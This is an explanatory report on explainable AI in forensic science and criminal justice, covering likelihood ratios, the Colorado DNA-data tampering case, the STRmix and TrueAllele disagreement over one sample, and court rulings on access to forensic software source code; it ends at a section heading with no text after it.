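# Explainable AI in forensic science and criminal justice

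## Why a forensic conclusion needs reasons

Forensic science is the use of scientific methods to answer questions in criminal investigations and trials, such as whose blood is on a sleeve or which shoe left a mark. Explainable AI is a branch of computer science in which researchers try to give people usable reasons for the outputs of artificial intelligence systems. The two fields now overlap because police forces, laboratories and prosecutors use AI to find suspects and interpret evidence. Many of these systems are black boxes, meaning that their users cannot see how they reached an output. Some are too complex for anyone to follow, and vendors keep the workings of others secret.

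The concern is a miscarriage of justice, in which a person is arrested, charged, imprisoned or convicted for something they did not do, or is convicted through an unfair process. Whether explanations from a machine would prevent miscarriages depends on where forensic errors come from. Many come from how people handle samples, write reports and testify in court, rather than from calculations.

### From trace to verdict

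A burglar climbs through a kitchen window and leaves a shoe mark on the tiled floor. An officer photographs the mark. Police then look for an investigative lead, which is information they can use to direct their search but should not treat as proof. They find a brand in a database of shoe soles and a name, Smith, in a shop's records. They seize Smith's shoes and send them to a laboratory, where an examiner compares them with the mark and writes a report of the result. A prosecutor uses the report to decide whether to charge Smith, and a defence lawyer uses it to decide whether to advise a guilty plea. If there is a trial, the examiner testifies and a judge or jury gives a verdict. Years later, an appeal court may have to decide whether the verdict can stand, using the report, the photographs and any notes the laboratory kept.

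Forensic evidence loses detail at each step between the photograph and the jury. The examiner's notes record less than the photograph shows, the report includes less than the notes, and jurors may remember only the word "match" from the testimony.

AI can be used at almost any point along this path. Singh and Devi (2026), in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*, list face recognition, which compares an image with a large database of faces; programs that sort terabytes of emails, chat logs and photographs from seized devices; tools for identifying speakers and handwriting; and reconstruction of crime scenes from sensor data and bullet paths. DNA laboratories also use probabilistic genotyping, software that weighs the evidence in mixed, faint or degraded samples. Some of these tools only produce leads, while others produce results that go before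 a jury. Singh and Devi credit them with speed and consistency, since an algorithm applies the same criteria to every case. However, a flawed algorithm will also repeat its flaw in every case.

### Five terms and one shoe mark

Suppose the laboratory compares Smith's shoe with the mark by computer. One program uses three facts about the sole. The tread pattern appears on 1 in 10 shoes in the region, the size on 1 in 5, and this degree of heel wear on 1 in 2. The program multiplies the three and prints 1 in 100. This is an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow the whole calculation from input to output. In *AI, Due Process, and Scientific Evidence* (2025), the law professor Brandon Garrett uses the term in much the same way, for a model that lets people see which factors went into a result and how the model combined them. A critic who can follow the calculation can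 also find its flaw, which is that multiplying is only correct if the three features are independent. If this tread sells mostly in Smith's size, more than 1 shoe in 100 will have all three.

Another program is a neural network, a model with millions of numerical settings that a computer adjusts by training on example pictures. It takes in a photograph of the mark and a picture of the shoe, and it outputs the same 1 in 100. Nobody can trace how it reached that figure. The laboratory may then run a separate method that colours in the parts of the photograph that most affected the output. The resulting heat map is a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards and that may not match what the model did. If the colour falls on the heel, the examiner will probably feel reassured, but the colour doesn't show how the network used the heel.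 Garrett reproduces an illustration by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which the method produces a heat map of a husky photograph for the wrong answer, "flute", as readily as for the right one, "husky".

Disclosure means giving the defence the code, data, settings and test results behind a piece of evidence. Smith's expert can then use the code and settings to rerun the comparison and see whether cropping the photograph differently changes the result. The expert can also check whether the training pictures include any marks on tiles.

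Traceability is the ability to follow a conclusion back to the items of evidence it rests on. Here that means tracing the figure in the report to photograph 14, taken on the kitchen floor at a stated hour, and to the left shoe in a sealed bag labelled with Smith's name. A program can calculate correctly and show every step but still use the wrong shoe, and only a record linking the result to the evidence would reveal the mistake.

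Validation measures how often a method errs by testing it on samples whose true answer is known, in conditions like those of the case. The laboratory might use known shoes to make 500 marks, many of them partial, on dusty tiles and count how often the program favours the wrong shoe. A network can do well on such a test even if nobody understands it, and a formula's transparency doesn't guarantee that it will do well or that anyone has tested it. This has led to a long dispute over whether defendants should have a legal right to interpretable models, as Garrett and Rudin argue, or whether tested accuracy is enough.

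### The likelihood ratio

Forensic reports often put a figure like the program's 1 in 100 into a standard form. A likelihood ratio states how many times more probable the evidence is if one proposition is true than if another is:

LR = P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)

E is the evidence that the tread, size and wear agree. H1 is the proposition that Smith's shoe left the mark, and H2 that some other shoe in the region did. The upright bar means "given that". If Smith's shoe left the mark, agreement on all three features is close to certain, so the top of the fraction is about 1. If another shoe left it, the chance of agreement is 1 in 100. The ratio is therefore about 1 / 0.01 = 100.

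People easily turn this around. They hear that another shoe would agree only 1% of the time and conclude that there is a 99% chance that Smith's shoe made the mark. Lawyers call this slip the prosecutor's fallacy. The probability that Smith's shoe made the mark depends on the other evidence as well, and Bayes' rule gives the connection:

odds after the shoe evidence = LR × odds before it

Suppose nothing else points to Smith, and 5,000 other people in the town could just as easily have been the burglar. The odds that Smith is the burglar are 1 to 5,000 before the shoe evidence. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 100 gives 1 to 50, or a probability of about 2%. Counting people gives the same answer, because about 50 of the 5,000 others own shoes that would also agree, making Smith one of roughly 51 candidates. Now suppose other evidence has already narrowed the field to Smith and one other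 man, each equally likely. The odds start at 1 to 1, and the same likelihood ratio raises them to 100 to 1, or a probability of about 99%.

Even a probability of 99% would only concern whether Smith's shoe left the mark. Smith may have left it while mending the window the day before, or he may have lent the shoes to somebody. The ratio also depends on the choice of alternative. If the defence says that Smith's brother did it, and the brother buys the same brand in the same size, only the heel wear distinguishes their shoes, and the ratio drops from 100 to 2. A jury therefore cannot interpret a ratio of 100 unless it hears which two propositions the laboratory compared.

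### Who uses a reason

Four people in a criminal case can use a stated reason, each for a different purpose. The examiner can use it to catch an error before the report goes out. If the heat map for the shoe comparison highlights the grout between the tiles, the examiner can see that something is wrong, discard the output and compare the mark by eye. This only works if the examiner has the time to look and the authority to overrule the software.

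Reasons give the defence something to contest. Garrett starts from the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, which requires at least notice and an opportunity to be heard before the state takes away life, liberty or property. That opportunity means little if the defence has only a number to answer. Contesting the number usually takes an expert. In research by Garrett and Gregory Mitchell, rebuttal by a defence expert could neutralise the prosecution's fingerprint evidence. The expert needs evidence to examine, and a heat map of a shoe would be a poor substitute for the photographs and the code.

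Judges and jurors need reasons to decide how much weight a conclusion deserves, or whether the jury should hear it at all. In *Washington v. Puloka*, a 2024 case that Garrett cites, the court considered AI-enhanced evidence. It found that admitting the evidence would confuse the issues and could lead to "a time-consuming trial within a trial" about the AI model's process, which other experts could not peer-review.

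A later court uses the reasons behind a forensic conclusion to reopen a case. By then the examiner may have retired and the vendor may have replaced the software several times. An explanation shown on a screen in 2026 will help in 2040 only if someone saved it with the inputs and the program version. Examiners and appeal courts also need different things. A coloured picture might be enough for an examiner, while an appeal court would learn much more from an unedited file from the laboratory's instrument.

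### Three conditions under which forensic work fails

Forensic work tends to fail under three conditions. The first is having too much data to read. A seized phone can hold more messages than any officer will open, and one of the unread messages may clear the suspect. The second is fragmentary evidence, such as a smudged print, a blurred face, or a trace of DNA from several people, like the mixture on which two DNA programs disagreed. AI developers have built tools for these first two conditions because software can read faster than people and can quantify faint signals.

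The remaining condition is weak laboratory practice, meaning poor training, poor supervision, skipped checks, contamination and fraud. It gets less attention in discussions of AI because better software does little to fix it. But a model depends on the data the laboratory gives it, so poor practice can affect its results too.

The most complete study of how these failures lead to wrongful convictions comes from the United States. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, asked the consultant John Morgan to study convictions in the National Registry of Exonerations, a database of people whom American courts convicted and later cleared. Morgan published the results in a report, *Forensic Testimony Archaeology* (2023), and a journal article, *Wrongful convictions and claims of false or misleading forensic evidence* (2023). Morgan reviewed 1,391 forensic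 examinations from 732 wrongful convictions that the registry had classed as involving false or misleading forensic evidence. According to Criminal Legal News, the examinations came from 34 disciplines, including the study of blood and other body fluids, forensic pathology and hair comparison.

Morgan sorted the errors into five types:

1. Misstatements in forensic reports. The examiner writes that Smith's shoe "made" the mark when the comparison supports only a ratio of 100.
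2. Errors of individualisation or classification. The examiner attributes the mark to the wrong shoe, or to the wrong brand.
3. Errors in testimony. The written report is careful, but the witness tells the jury that no other shoe could have done it.
4. Problems with the trial and with officers of the court, such as a prosecutor who holds back a second laboratory's result.
5. Problems in handling and reporting evidence, such as a lost photograph or a swapped bag.

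(The shoe examples are illustrations and do not come from Morgan's cases.)

Problems with how reports or testimony communicated a result were more common than wrong identifications or classifications, which made up less than half of the errors. Morgan found that these wrong conclusions often went together with an incompetent or fraudulent examiner, a discipline without an adequate scientific foundation, or an organisation that fell short in training, management, governance or resources.

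This matters for explainable AI because most of the field's effort goes into explaining how a model turns an input into an answer, the step that corresponds most closely to Morgan's second type. However, the study covers only overturned convictions, so it gives no error rate for forensic work in general and probably under-represents errors that leave no visible trace. The National Institute of Justice also quotes an earlier analysis of the same registry by Samuel Gross and Michael Shaffer, who warned that it is sometimes impossible to tell one type of forensic error from another. Many of the convictions involved methods such as hair comparison, in which a person did all the interpreting, so cases built on AI evidence could have a different mix of errors.

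### The Colorado DNA analyst

Yvonne "Missy" Woods worked on DNA evidence for 29 years at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation (CBI), which runs the state's forensic laboratory. In September 2023, a CBI intern researching whether certain swabs in sexual assault kits had scientific value found that information was missing from a case Woods had handled in 2018, according to the bureau's internal affairs report, *Report of Investigation* (Hassenstab, 2024). No AI system was involved in what went wrong.

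A DNA laboratory first measures how much DNA a swab holds and how much of it is male. If a swab from a female victim contains male DNA, the laboratory then develops a profile of the man. It also runs blanks, which are tubes that hold only the chemicals. DNA in a blank indicates contamination, and the analyst has to find the cause and repeat the work. *Former Colorado DNA analyst pleads guilty to manipulating data* (Gionet and McRae, 2026) reports that investigators alleged Woods deleted values in more than 30 sexual assault cases and reported finding no male DNA when the samples contained male DNA or showed possible contamination that called for a retest. Investigators also said that she sometimes repeatedly retested samples until she got the results she wanted.

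Forensic Magazine's *Over 1,000 Cases Impacted by Misconduct from Former CBI Forensic Scientist* describes how deleting the male DNA data let her close a case without developing the male profile. She seems to have done this to save time, since an arrest affidavit says she told investigators that she changed data to finish cases more quickly. Investigators did not find that she had invented matches, but a report of "no male DNA" could still end the search for the man who left the DNA and deprive a defendant of a profile that might have excluded him.

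Reviewers at the bureau checked her batches from 2008 to 2023 and found traces of the deletions. For some blanks and evidence samples, the instrument had registered a DNA signal but the quantity was missing. In some cases the entire row for male DNA was missing. The reviewers then began comparing the files saved on the instruments with the numbers in her notes.

The bureau has acknowledged problems in 1,045 of the more than 10,780 cases Woods worked on, about one in ten, as Deam reported in *Colorado Bureau of Investigation (CBI) DNA Testing Crisis* (2026). Courts have overturned at least one murder conviction, that of Michael Clark, who left prison in April 2025 after serving 12 years for a 1994 killing. His lawyers had argued that Woods mishandled the DNA evidence. Boulder's district attorney says the DNA was not the only problem with the case, and prosecutors want to try Clark again. In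 two other homicide cases, prosecutors accepted plea deals for lesser sentences because they feared Woods's involvement would lead to acquittals, according to ABC News' *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data* (2026). State officials put the possible cost of the response at more than $11 million.

People inside the laboratory had raised concerns long before. In 2014 a coworker questioned her testing in a case and told a technical leader, The Colorado Sun reported. In 2018, after an accusation that she had manipulated data, the bureau took her off casework, carried out a review and then put her back. The bureau's director now says that it missed the signs for years and has made changes to prevent a recurrence (Vaccarelli, 2026, *Colorado Bureau of Investigation director says department missed signs*), while the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)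 calls what happened a cover-up.

Defendants then had to go to court to get the records. In June 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court directed defence lawyers seeking withheld information about Woods to the courts of Jefferson County, where the bureau is based (*Colorado justices say access to Missy Woods data must be litigated*, Colorado Politics, 2025). In a later dispute over her file, the justices ruled 5 to 1 that a trial judge could order a body outside the criminal case to disclose information to the defence (The Denver Gazette, 2026). By February 2026, Deam reported, a judge had ordered the bureau to open up thousands of past cases.

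Prosecutors charged Woods with 102 felonies in January 2025. She pleaded guilty in June 2026 to four: cybercrime, perjury, attempting to influence a public servant and forgery. On September 8 a judge sentenced her to 10 years in prison.

The legal consequences are not yet settled. In August 2026 a Weld County judge, Vicente Vigil, dismissed a child sexual assault case against Daniel Eatinger for "outrageous government misconduct" because Woods had done the first analysis. Prosecutors say a retest relied on none of her work. All 23 of Colorado's elected district attorneys argue that a court should not dismiss a case without finding a concrete injury to that defendant, while defence and ACLU lawyers point to the bureau's failure to disclose what she had done. The Colorado Supreme Court will hear the dispute on January 13, 2027, according to The Denver Focal's *Colorado Supreme Court to weigh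 Weld County DNA dismissal* (2026).

The ACLU has also asked that court to shift the burden of proof to the state, which would have to show that no misconduct occurred in a given case. It says in its filing that the years of delay led to the loss of instrument data, without which it may be impossible to tell whether Woods altered other results. The Denver Focal's *ACLU Seeks Supreme Court Review of Colorado DNA Scandal, Alleges Years-Long Cover-Up* (2026) also reports the bureau's response that the judicial process is the best place to settle questions about individual cases.

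### Which errors an explanation could expose

An explanation of a model's output is most likely to expose errors made by the model itself. If the shoe program relied on the grout, or treated two linked features as independent, a faithful account of the calculation would reveal it. An account that lists the inputs can also reveal a wrong input. Garrett cites research by Rudin and colleagues suggesting that scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, may often be miscomputed, and he notes that typing errors are common in criminal justice data. A defendant with two prior convictions can object without an expert's help if the account lists four.

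An explanation offers limited protection against misstatements in reports and testimony, since a witness can still exaggerate. But if the software prints the two propositions and the likelihood ratio in plain words, the examiner has a correct sentence to copy, and the defence can use it to challenge testimony that departs from it.

Explaining a model's conclusion may make matters worse when the sample is contaminated. In June 2024, a criminalist at New York City's forensic biology laboratory examined a sexual assault case and then contaminated two property-crime cases. If a model had interpreted the DNA in the property cases, it could have analyzed the samples perfectly and cited the right features in its explanation, but the result would still have been misleading about the crime. A clear explanation might have made that result more persuasive to a jury. Blanks and a record of what else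 the examiner handled that day can catch some contamination.

Altered or deleted data is an even harder problem. When Woods removed the male DNA from a result, there was no male profile for any program to interpret, and so no output to explain. A model given the edited figures would have explained those figures faithfully. The tampering was exposed after an intern noticed missing information in an old case. Reviewers then found more missing values across Woods's batches, and only after that did they check the numbers in her notes against the instruments' own files. Following a reported figure back to the raw file in this way is called traceability, and a defence expert with both the notes and the files could attempt the same check. Singh and Devi repeat a recommendation that laboratories preserve the calibration records, software version and audit logs of a forensic algorithm, as they would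 for any other instrument. An audit log records who changed what and when, so it would be more useful than a heat map against this kind of fraud, provided that the analyst cannot edit it.

Software could help with the checking. A one-line rule can find a blank that has a DNA signal but no quantity, without AI, and a laboratory could run that rule on every batch each night. Somebody would then have to follow up on what it found. People warned Woods's superiors in 2014 and 2018, but she kept handling cases until 2023.

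## Two DNA programs that disagreed about one sample

In a federal drug case in California, two programs interpreted the same item of DNA evidence, and their results differed by a factor of at least 50,000. Government forensic institutes in New Zealand and South Australia developed one of the programs, STRmix, and the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics makes the other, TrueAllele. Both do probabilistic genotyping, and laboratories buy such software to interpret fragmentary evidence like this sample.

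### From peaks to a ratio

A forensic DNA test examines about 20 places on the chromosomes, called loci, where a short piece of DNA repeats several times. The number of repeats varies from person to person. Everyone has two versions, or alleles, at each locus, one from each parent. Someone with 12 repeats on one chromosome and 14 on the other is a "12,14" at that locus. The laboratory copies the DNA millions of times, and an instrument sorts the copies by length and draws a graph with a peak for each allele. Analysts measure peak height in relative fluorescence units (rfu), and a higher peak generally means more DNA.

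One person's DNA gives at most two true peaks at a locus, so an analyst can usually read it by eye, but mixtures are harder. Suppose the graph for one locus has tall peaks at 12 and 14 and small ones at 13 and 17. The tall peaks probably come from one person who left a lot of DNA. The peak at 13 may be stutter, a by-product that forms when copying slips and produces fragments one repeat shorter than the 14 allele. The peak at 17 may be a second person's allele, or it may be drop-in, a stray fragment that doesn't belong to the sample. The second person may also have a 12 or a 14 hidden under a tall peak, or an allele that is missing because there was too little DNA to copy (drop-out). Sallavaci (2025), in *Algorithms on Trial*, lists all of these among the reasons mixtures are so difficult to interpret.

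The laboratory first decides which peaks to count. Its analytical threshold is the height below which it treats a peak as possible noise. If the peak at 13 is 35 rfu high and the peak at 17 is 60, a threshold of 30 keeps both. A threshold of 40 removes the 13, and a threshold of 70 removes every visible trace of the second person. High thresholds therefore protect against noise but also discard some real DNA data. Mark Perlin, the founder of Cybergenetics, has long objected to that loss. Perlin, Dormer and colleagues argue in *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (2014) that thresholds discard considerable identifying information. TrueAllele models the noise instead of using a threshold.

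The analyst usually tells the program how many people contributed to the sample, although researchers are developing machine learning to estimate this number. A wrong number can do harm in either direction. Lemieux (2025), in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, summarises evidence that the forensic scientist Keith Inman gave for the defence in that murder case. Inman said that too low a count could shrink the ratio for a true contributor, or falsely include or exclude someone.

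Suppose the contributor count is two, the threshold is 30, and the program assigns the main contributor the genotype 12,14 with certainty. It then scores every pair of alleles the second person could have by how well that pair would account for the peaks. The figures below are invented.

| Second person's alleles | Fit with the peaks | Share of population | Fit × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 17 | 0.5 | 4% | 0.020 |
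| 17, plus a hidden 12 or 14 | 0.8 | 10% | 0.080 |
| Any other pair | 0.001 | 86% | 0.001 |

The likelihood ratio for this locus is:

LR = fit of the defendant's alleles / sum of (fit × share) over all pairs

The top of the fraction is for the case where the defendant is the second person. The bottom, about 0.101 here, is for the case where the second person is somebody unknown, who could have any pair of alleles. If the defendant is a 13,17, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.101, or about 5 in favour of his having contributed. If he is a 15,16, neither of his alleles is on the graph, so he could be the second person only if both had dropped out and the 17 had come from somewhere else. The ratio is then 0.001 / 0.101, or about 1/100, which is the same as 100 in favour of his not having contributed.

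That last figure depends almost entirely on the 0.001, which is the program's estimate of how often faint alleles vanish and stray ones appear. If the estimate were 0.01, the support for exclusion would drop from 100 to 11. The program multiplies the ratios from all the loci together, so modest differences between two models compound. If one program's ratio in favour of exclusion is 1.67 times another's at each of 21 loci, their final ratios will differ by a factor of nearly 50,000.

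Real programs also have to estimate how much DNA each person left and how badly it has degraded. There are too many combinations to score them all, so STRmix samples them with a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo, according to the review *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*. The program proposes a combination, predicts the peaks it would produce and compares them with the real ones. It then changes the combination slightly and tries again, mostly keeping changes that improve the fit. The combinations it returns to most often get the most weight. No one could repeat this by hand, so the program isn't an interpretable model in the sense used for the shoe example, even though a geneticist can discuss each of its parts.

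### What the two numbers meant for the defendant

Thompson (2023) made the case public in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*. Both programs' results supported the proposition that the defendant was not a contributor to the sample, but they differed in strength. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

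If the odds were even before the test, a ratio of 24 makes them 24 to 1 that he did not contribute, or a 4% chance that he did. A ratio of 1.2 million leaves a chance of about 1 in 1.2 million, and a ratio of 16.7 million leaves about 1 in 16.7 million. Most people would say all three results point away from him.

The gap matters much more if other evidence points strongly towards him, because the choice of program could then decide which way the evidence as a whole points. If the other evidence had put the odds at 1,000 to 1 that his DNA was on the package, a ratio of 24 would reduce them to about 42 to 1, a probability of 98%. A ratio of 1.2 million would reduce the probability to less than 0.1%.

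No jury had to deal with the disagreement between the programs, because the case ended in a plea agreement that the court approved in March 2023. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) describe the outcome in *Commentary on*, a letter to the journal that published Thompson's article. A laboratory had tested two drug packages at the defendant's request, and the prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge because of the DNA evidence. The DNA could not have settled possession anyway, since a person can own a package without leaving detectable DNA on it.

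### Three accounts of the gap

Thompson compared the programs' results locus by locus and traced their disagreement to differences in modelling, in analytical thresholds and in the proportions of DNA that each program attributed to the contributors. He criticised TrueAllele's procedure for assigning ratios at some loci as ad hoc. He concluded that such results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions" and called for validation on samples that closely resemble those in casework. He also found some standard wording in both programs' reports and testimony misleading.

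Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2024) gave a simpler explanation in *Commentary On*, another letter to the journal. They said the programs had received different input data, and that making the inputs more alike would bring the outputs closer. John Buckleton, one of the letter's four authors, helped develop STRmix. The four strongly objected to Thompson's suggestion that analysts vary the threshold in casework to see how the ratio responds, because an analyst would end up with several ratios and no sound basis for choosing among them. They argued that analysts should instead ask whether the extra peaks are reliable data, which most laboratories already decide when they set their thresholds.

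This is a good argument against choosing a threshold after seeing the ratios, because an analyst could pick whichever one suited the prosecution. It is a weaker argument against telling the court that the result depends on the threshold. Kalafut and colleagues also disagreed with Thompson about what to do when the number of contributors was uncertain. If two and three people were both plausible, Thompson wanted the laboratory to report a ratio for each, while Kalafut and colleagues wanted the program to weigh the possible numbers and combine them into one figure.

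Perlin, Butt and Wilson reported that TrueAllele had used 210 peaks across all 21 loci, while STRmix, with a threshold of 40 rfu, had used 24 peaks across 14 loci. They then reran STRmix on the same data at thresholds from 0 to 90 rfu. The table shows the results they reported alongside the original ones.

| Program | Threshold (rfu) | Peaks used | Ratio in favour of non-contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
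| STRmix, rerun | 90 | 11 | 3.35 |
| STRmix, original | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| STRmix, rerun | 20 | 38 | 30.5 million |
| STRmix, rerun | 10 | 54 | 4.8 million |
| TrueAllele, original | none | 210 | 1.2 million |

(It is a coincidence that 24 peaks gave a ratio of 24.)

The reruns explain much of the gap. With no change to its model, STRmix's ratio rose from 24 to a figure in the millions once the program could use the fainter peaks. However, the results don't fit the letter's summary that more data yielded more information. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 rfu added 16 peaks but cut the ratio to less than a sixth of its previous value. According to the letter, an informative analysis of a two-person mixture also needs at least three or four peaks per locus. The strongest ratio came from 38 peaks across 14 or more loci, an average of fewer than three per locus.

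No rerun can rule out that some of the peaks below 40 rfu were noise, and if they were, both programs could have reached similar answers from the same bad data. The reruns also strengthen part of Thompson's case, because changing a threshold that people had chosen moved the ratio by a factor of more than a million.

Perlin, Butt and Wilson correct Thompson on some details. He had tried to explain why TrueAllele gave zero probability to two pairs of alleles, but the program had given them probabilities of 0.00022 and 0.00018. They also reply that the supposedly ad hoc cutoff came from a validation study of the effects of drop-out. A complete record of the program's output and settings, with the reasons for each setting, could have resolved both points before anyone published.

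Thompson shows convincingly that a single ratio hides choices a court should know about. He does not show that either program malfunctioned, and the two replies make it likely that most of the difference between their results came from the input data. None of the three accounts establishes which ratio was more trustworthy.

### Courts and the source code

Defence lawyers have instead fought mostly over the source code, the text that programmers write and a computer turns into a working program. A company can publish a sound mathematical method and still make mistakes in the code.

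New York City's medical examiner built its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). In 2016 a federal judge ordered access to its code, and an examination revealed a serious flaw that tended to overestimate the likelihood of guilt, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny*. The judge later lifted the order keeping the code confidential, and the news organisation ProPublica published the code. The city replaced FST with STRmix.

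FST then helped a defendant in New Jersey. Police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd in April 2017, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. TrueAllele linked one of the accused, Corey Pickett, to DNA on a revolver and a ski mask. Conventional analysis had already identified him as the main source of DNA in two samples from the mask, so TrueAllele's result mattered most for the revolver. The trial judge refused Pickett's lawyers access to TrueAllele's code. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed that decision.

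The judges relied on a distinction in a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology between whether a method is scientifically valid and whether the software carries it out correctly. Independent evaluators should check both. The court found that nobody had done the second check for TrueAllele. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need can have the code, design documents, bug reports and change logs under a protective order that keeps them confidential. Trial judges must consider whether the request has a rational basis, including support from expert testimony; how specific it is; how the court can protect the company's property; and anything else particular to the case.

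Three weeks later, a federal judge in Pittsburgh followed this reasoning in *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, 2021). Prosecutors had charged Ellis over a handgun recovered from a car. Cybergenetics concluded that the DNA on the gun probably came from four people, and that the DNA evidence was 21.4 trillion times more probable if Ellis was one of them than if he was not. Judge Donetta Ambrose called this evidence central to the case and ordered the company to produce its code under a protective order.

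The terms of access limited what reviewers could do. The Markup reported that defence teams in the two cases were initially told that their experts would get a read-only iPad and could take notes only with pen and paper. They later won an electronic copy that they could run and test. Perlin estimated that one person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to review TrueAllele's 170,000 lines. The defence disputed this estimate.

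The computer scientists Heimdahl and Matthews (2020) had called TrueAllele a black box in *Declaration of Dr. Mats Heimdahl and Dr. Jeanna Matthews*. They also cited an industry average of six flaws per 1,000 lines of code, which would mean about 1,000 flaws in the program. That general average is a reason to examine the code, but it can't show whether any of those flaws would change a likelihood ratio.

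### What the reviewers found

Ellis pleaded guilty, so no court ruled on what his experts had found. One of them later testified for Hunter Anderson, another Pennsylvania defendant in a gun case. The expert would have liked more access than he got in Ellis's case, but he identified no specific problem from that review to support the claim about average error rates. The protective order from Ellis's case was still in force, and Anderson's lawyers had not asked for relief from it. The public record therefore contains neither a flaw from that review nor a finding that the code is sound.

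More detail about STRmix emerged from the prosecution of Paul Caneiro over the 2018 killing of four members of a family in Colts Neck, New Jersey. The judge, Lemieux, heard twelve days of testimony and argument. Nathan Adams, a systems engineer who had reviewed several DNA programs, had access to the code of one version for three days in November 2022. He couldn't get it to run, partly because he lacked a licence file, so he couldn't confirm that it was the code the laboratory had used. The judge criticised him for not asking the developers for more help and gave his opinions minimal weight. Adams listed departures from software engineering norms but gave no specific example of unreliable code.

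Another defence expert, Paul Martin, had similar trouble but contacted the developers, who solved it. He looked over two versions and called the code professional and well written. He noticed that the older version lacked a safeguard against numbers growing too large for the memory set aside for them. But he had not been looking for bugs, and he reviewed the code only as deeply as the defence had hired him to. In March 2025 the judge admitted the STRmix evidence.

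Accounts of past errors in STRmix also conflict. In the Pickett decision, the Appellate Division wrote that after the developers had to reveal the code in 2015, analysts discovered coding errors that had produced misleading results. STRmix (2021) responded that briefs in that case contained some incorrect information about the program. Heimdahl had taken a claim about ratios that needed recalculating from newspaper reports and repeated it in his Pickett brief. Cross-examination in the Caneiro hearing showed that the claim was inaccurate. But the developers have acknowledged bugs that affected 60 cases in Australia, according to The Markup.

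The most important recent ruling is *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026), from the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Pennsylvania's state police laboratory could not say whether Anderson's DNA was in a mixture from a gun. TrueAllele gave a ratio of 11.5 trillion in favour of his having contributed. Anderson asked the court to exclude the TrueAllele result under the *Daubert* test, which federal judges use to decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear.

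The court held that he did not need the source code for this purpose, because the defence could test the program without it. His lawyers had access to the algorithm, a log of changes to the code and a computer running TrueAllele. They also had the DNA profiles from the case and about 27,000 others from a university laboratory. Cybergenetics had run the evidence through five unaffiliated programs and got a similar ratio from each. The company wrote about the same comparison in the trade magazine Forensic, arguing that testing software on data is a better use of time than spending years reading its code (*How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*).

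After this ruling, a defendant could still ask for the code under other rules. Bove wrote that "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device" and pointed to rules that require prosecutors to disclose evidence. The court also did not review the order in Ellis. The opinion mistakenly says that a "positive" likelihood ratio supports the proposition that the defendant contributed. The ratio has to be greater than 1 to do that. All of these ratios are positive numbers, including the 1/24 that favoured the defendant in California.

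Other courts have mostly sided with Cybergenetics. In February 2026 a Georgia trial court denied access to the code in a case against Royheem Deeds, according to the company's list *TrueAllele Source Code*, which includes far more refusals than orders to disclose. The company's *Appellate Decisions* (2026) counts more than fifty rulings that admitted TrueAllele evidence, including one by Louisiana's Supreme Court about six months before the Georgia ruling. But trial courts in Maryland and Louisiana have excluded such evidence, according to Murphy's *Give Me Liberty or Give Me the Source Code* (2024).

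### Code, settings and tests

In the California case, the threshold setting and the number of peaks entered accounted for much of the gap between the two programs' results, and nobody needed the source code to discover this. An expert with the instrument's data file and a working copy of STRmix could repeat the reruns. A laboratory could make this easier by listing the threshold, the peaks it used, the assumed number of contributors and the ratio at each locus in every report.

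Reviewing source code can expose a different kind of error, in which the program does something its users don't know about. FST is the clearest example. But code review is a poor way to explain an individual result, especially when the reviewer can't run the program. Adams spent three days with code that he couldn't match to the casework version, which gave the defence very little to use.

Validation on comparable samples is needed to show how often a program gives misleading results for samples as faint as this one, because the settings and code can't show it. The *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* review describes a study in which 31 laboratories tested STRmix on 2,825 mixtures and found consistent performance. It also reports that STRmix and the open-source program EuroForMix usually agree on mixtures to within a factor of ten. These results suggest that a 50,000-fold gap is exceptional, but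 they don't establish how a program performs on a particular kind of very faint mixture.

Caneiro's lawyers made this argument about Bode Technology, the private laboratory that had analysed some of the evidence. Sellitti and Lerer (2025), in *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, argued that Bode had not validated STRmix on any sample in which the smaller contributor left less than 25 picograms of DNA (roughly the amount in four cells) or made up less than 5% of the mixture. Only two of its test samples were at those limits. They said Bode had also not tested mixtures from relatives, who share many alleles, although some of the case samples might have contained DNA from close relatives. The judge found that none of the samples was beyond STRmix's capabilities and left the objections for cross-examination. The complaint was still more specific than anything the code reviews had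 produced, and testing new mixtures could have settled much of it.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, issued its final report on DNA mixtures in December 2024. Bove noted that the agency kept its statement that there is too little public data for an external and independent assessment of probabilistic genotyping. The court considered peer review and general acceptance among forensic DNA specialists sufficient for admissibility. Of the 42 validation studies the government cited for TrueAllele, eight had been peer-reviewed, and Perlin co-wrote seven of those.

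Tests can also check some ratios much better than others. If a program's ratios are sound, a result of 24 in favour of non-contribution should turn up about 24 times as often among people who didn't contribute as among people who did. A laboratory could check that with a few hundred mixtures of known origin, but it would need millions to check a ratio of 1.2 million. Experts therefore calculate the tiny error rates they quote for such large ratios, rather than counting errors in tests. Perlin's study with Virginia's forensic laboratory measured a false-positive rate of 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000, but in Anderson's case he estimated the chance of error at about 1 in 146 trillion.

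## A laboratory tool that explains its DNA predictions

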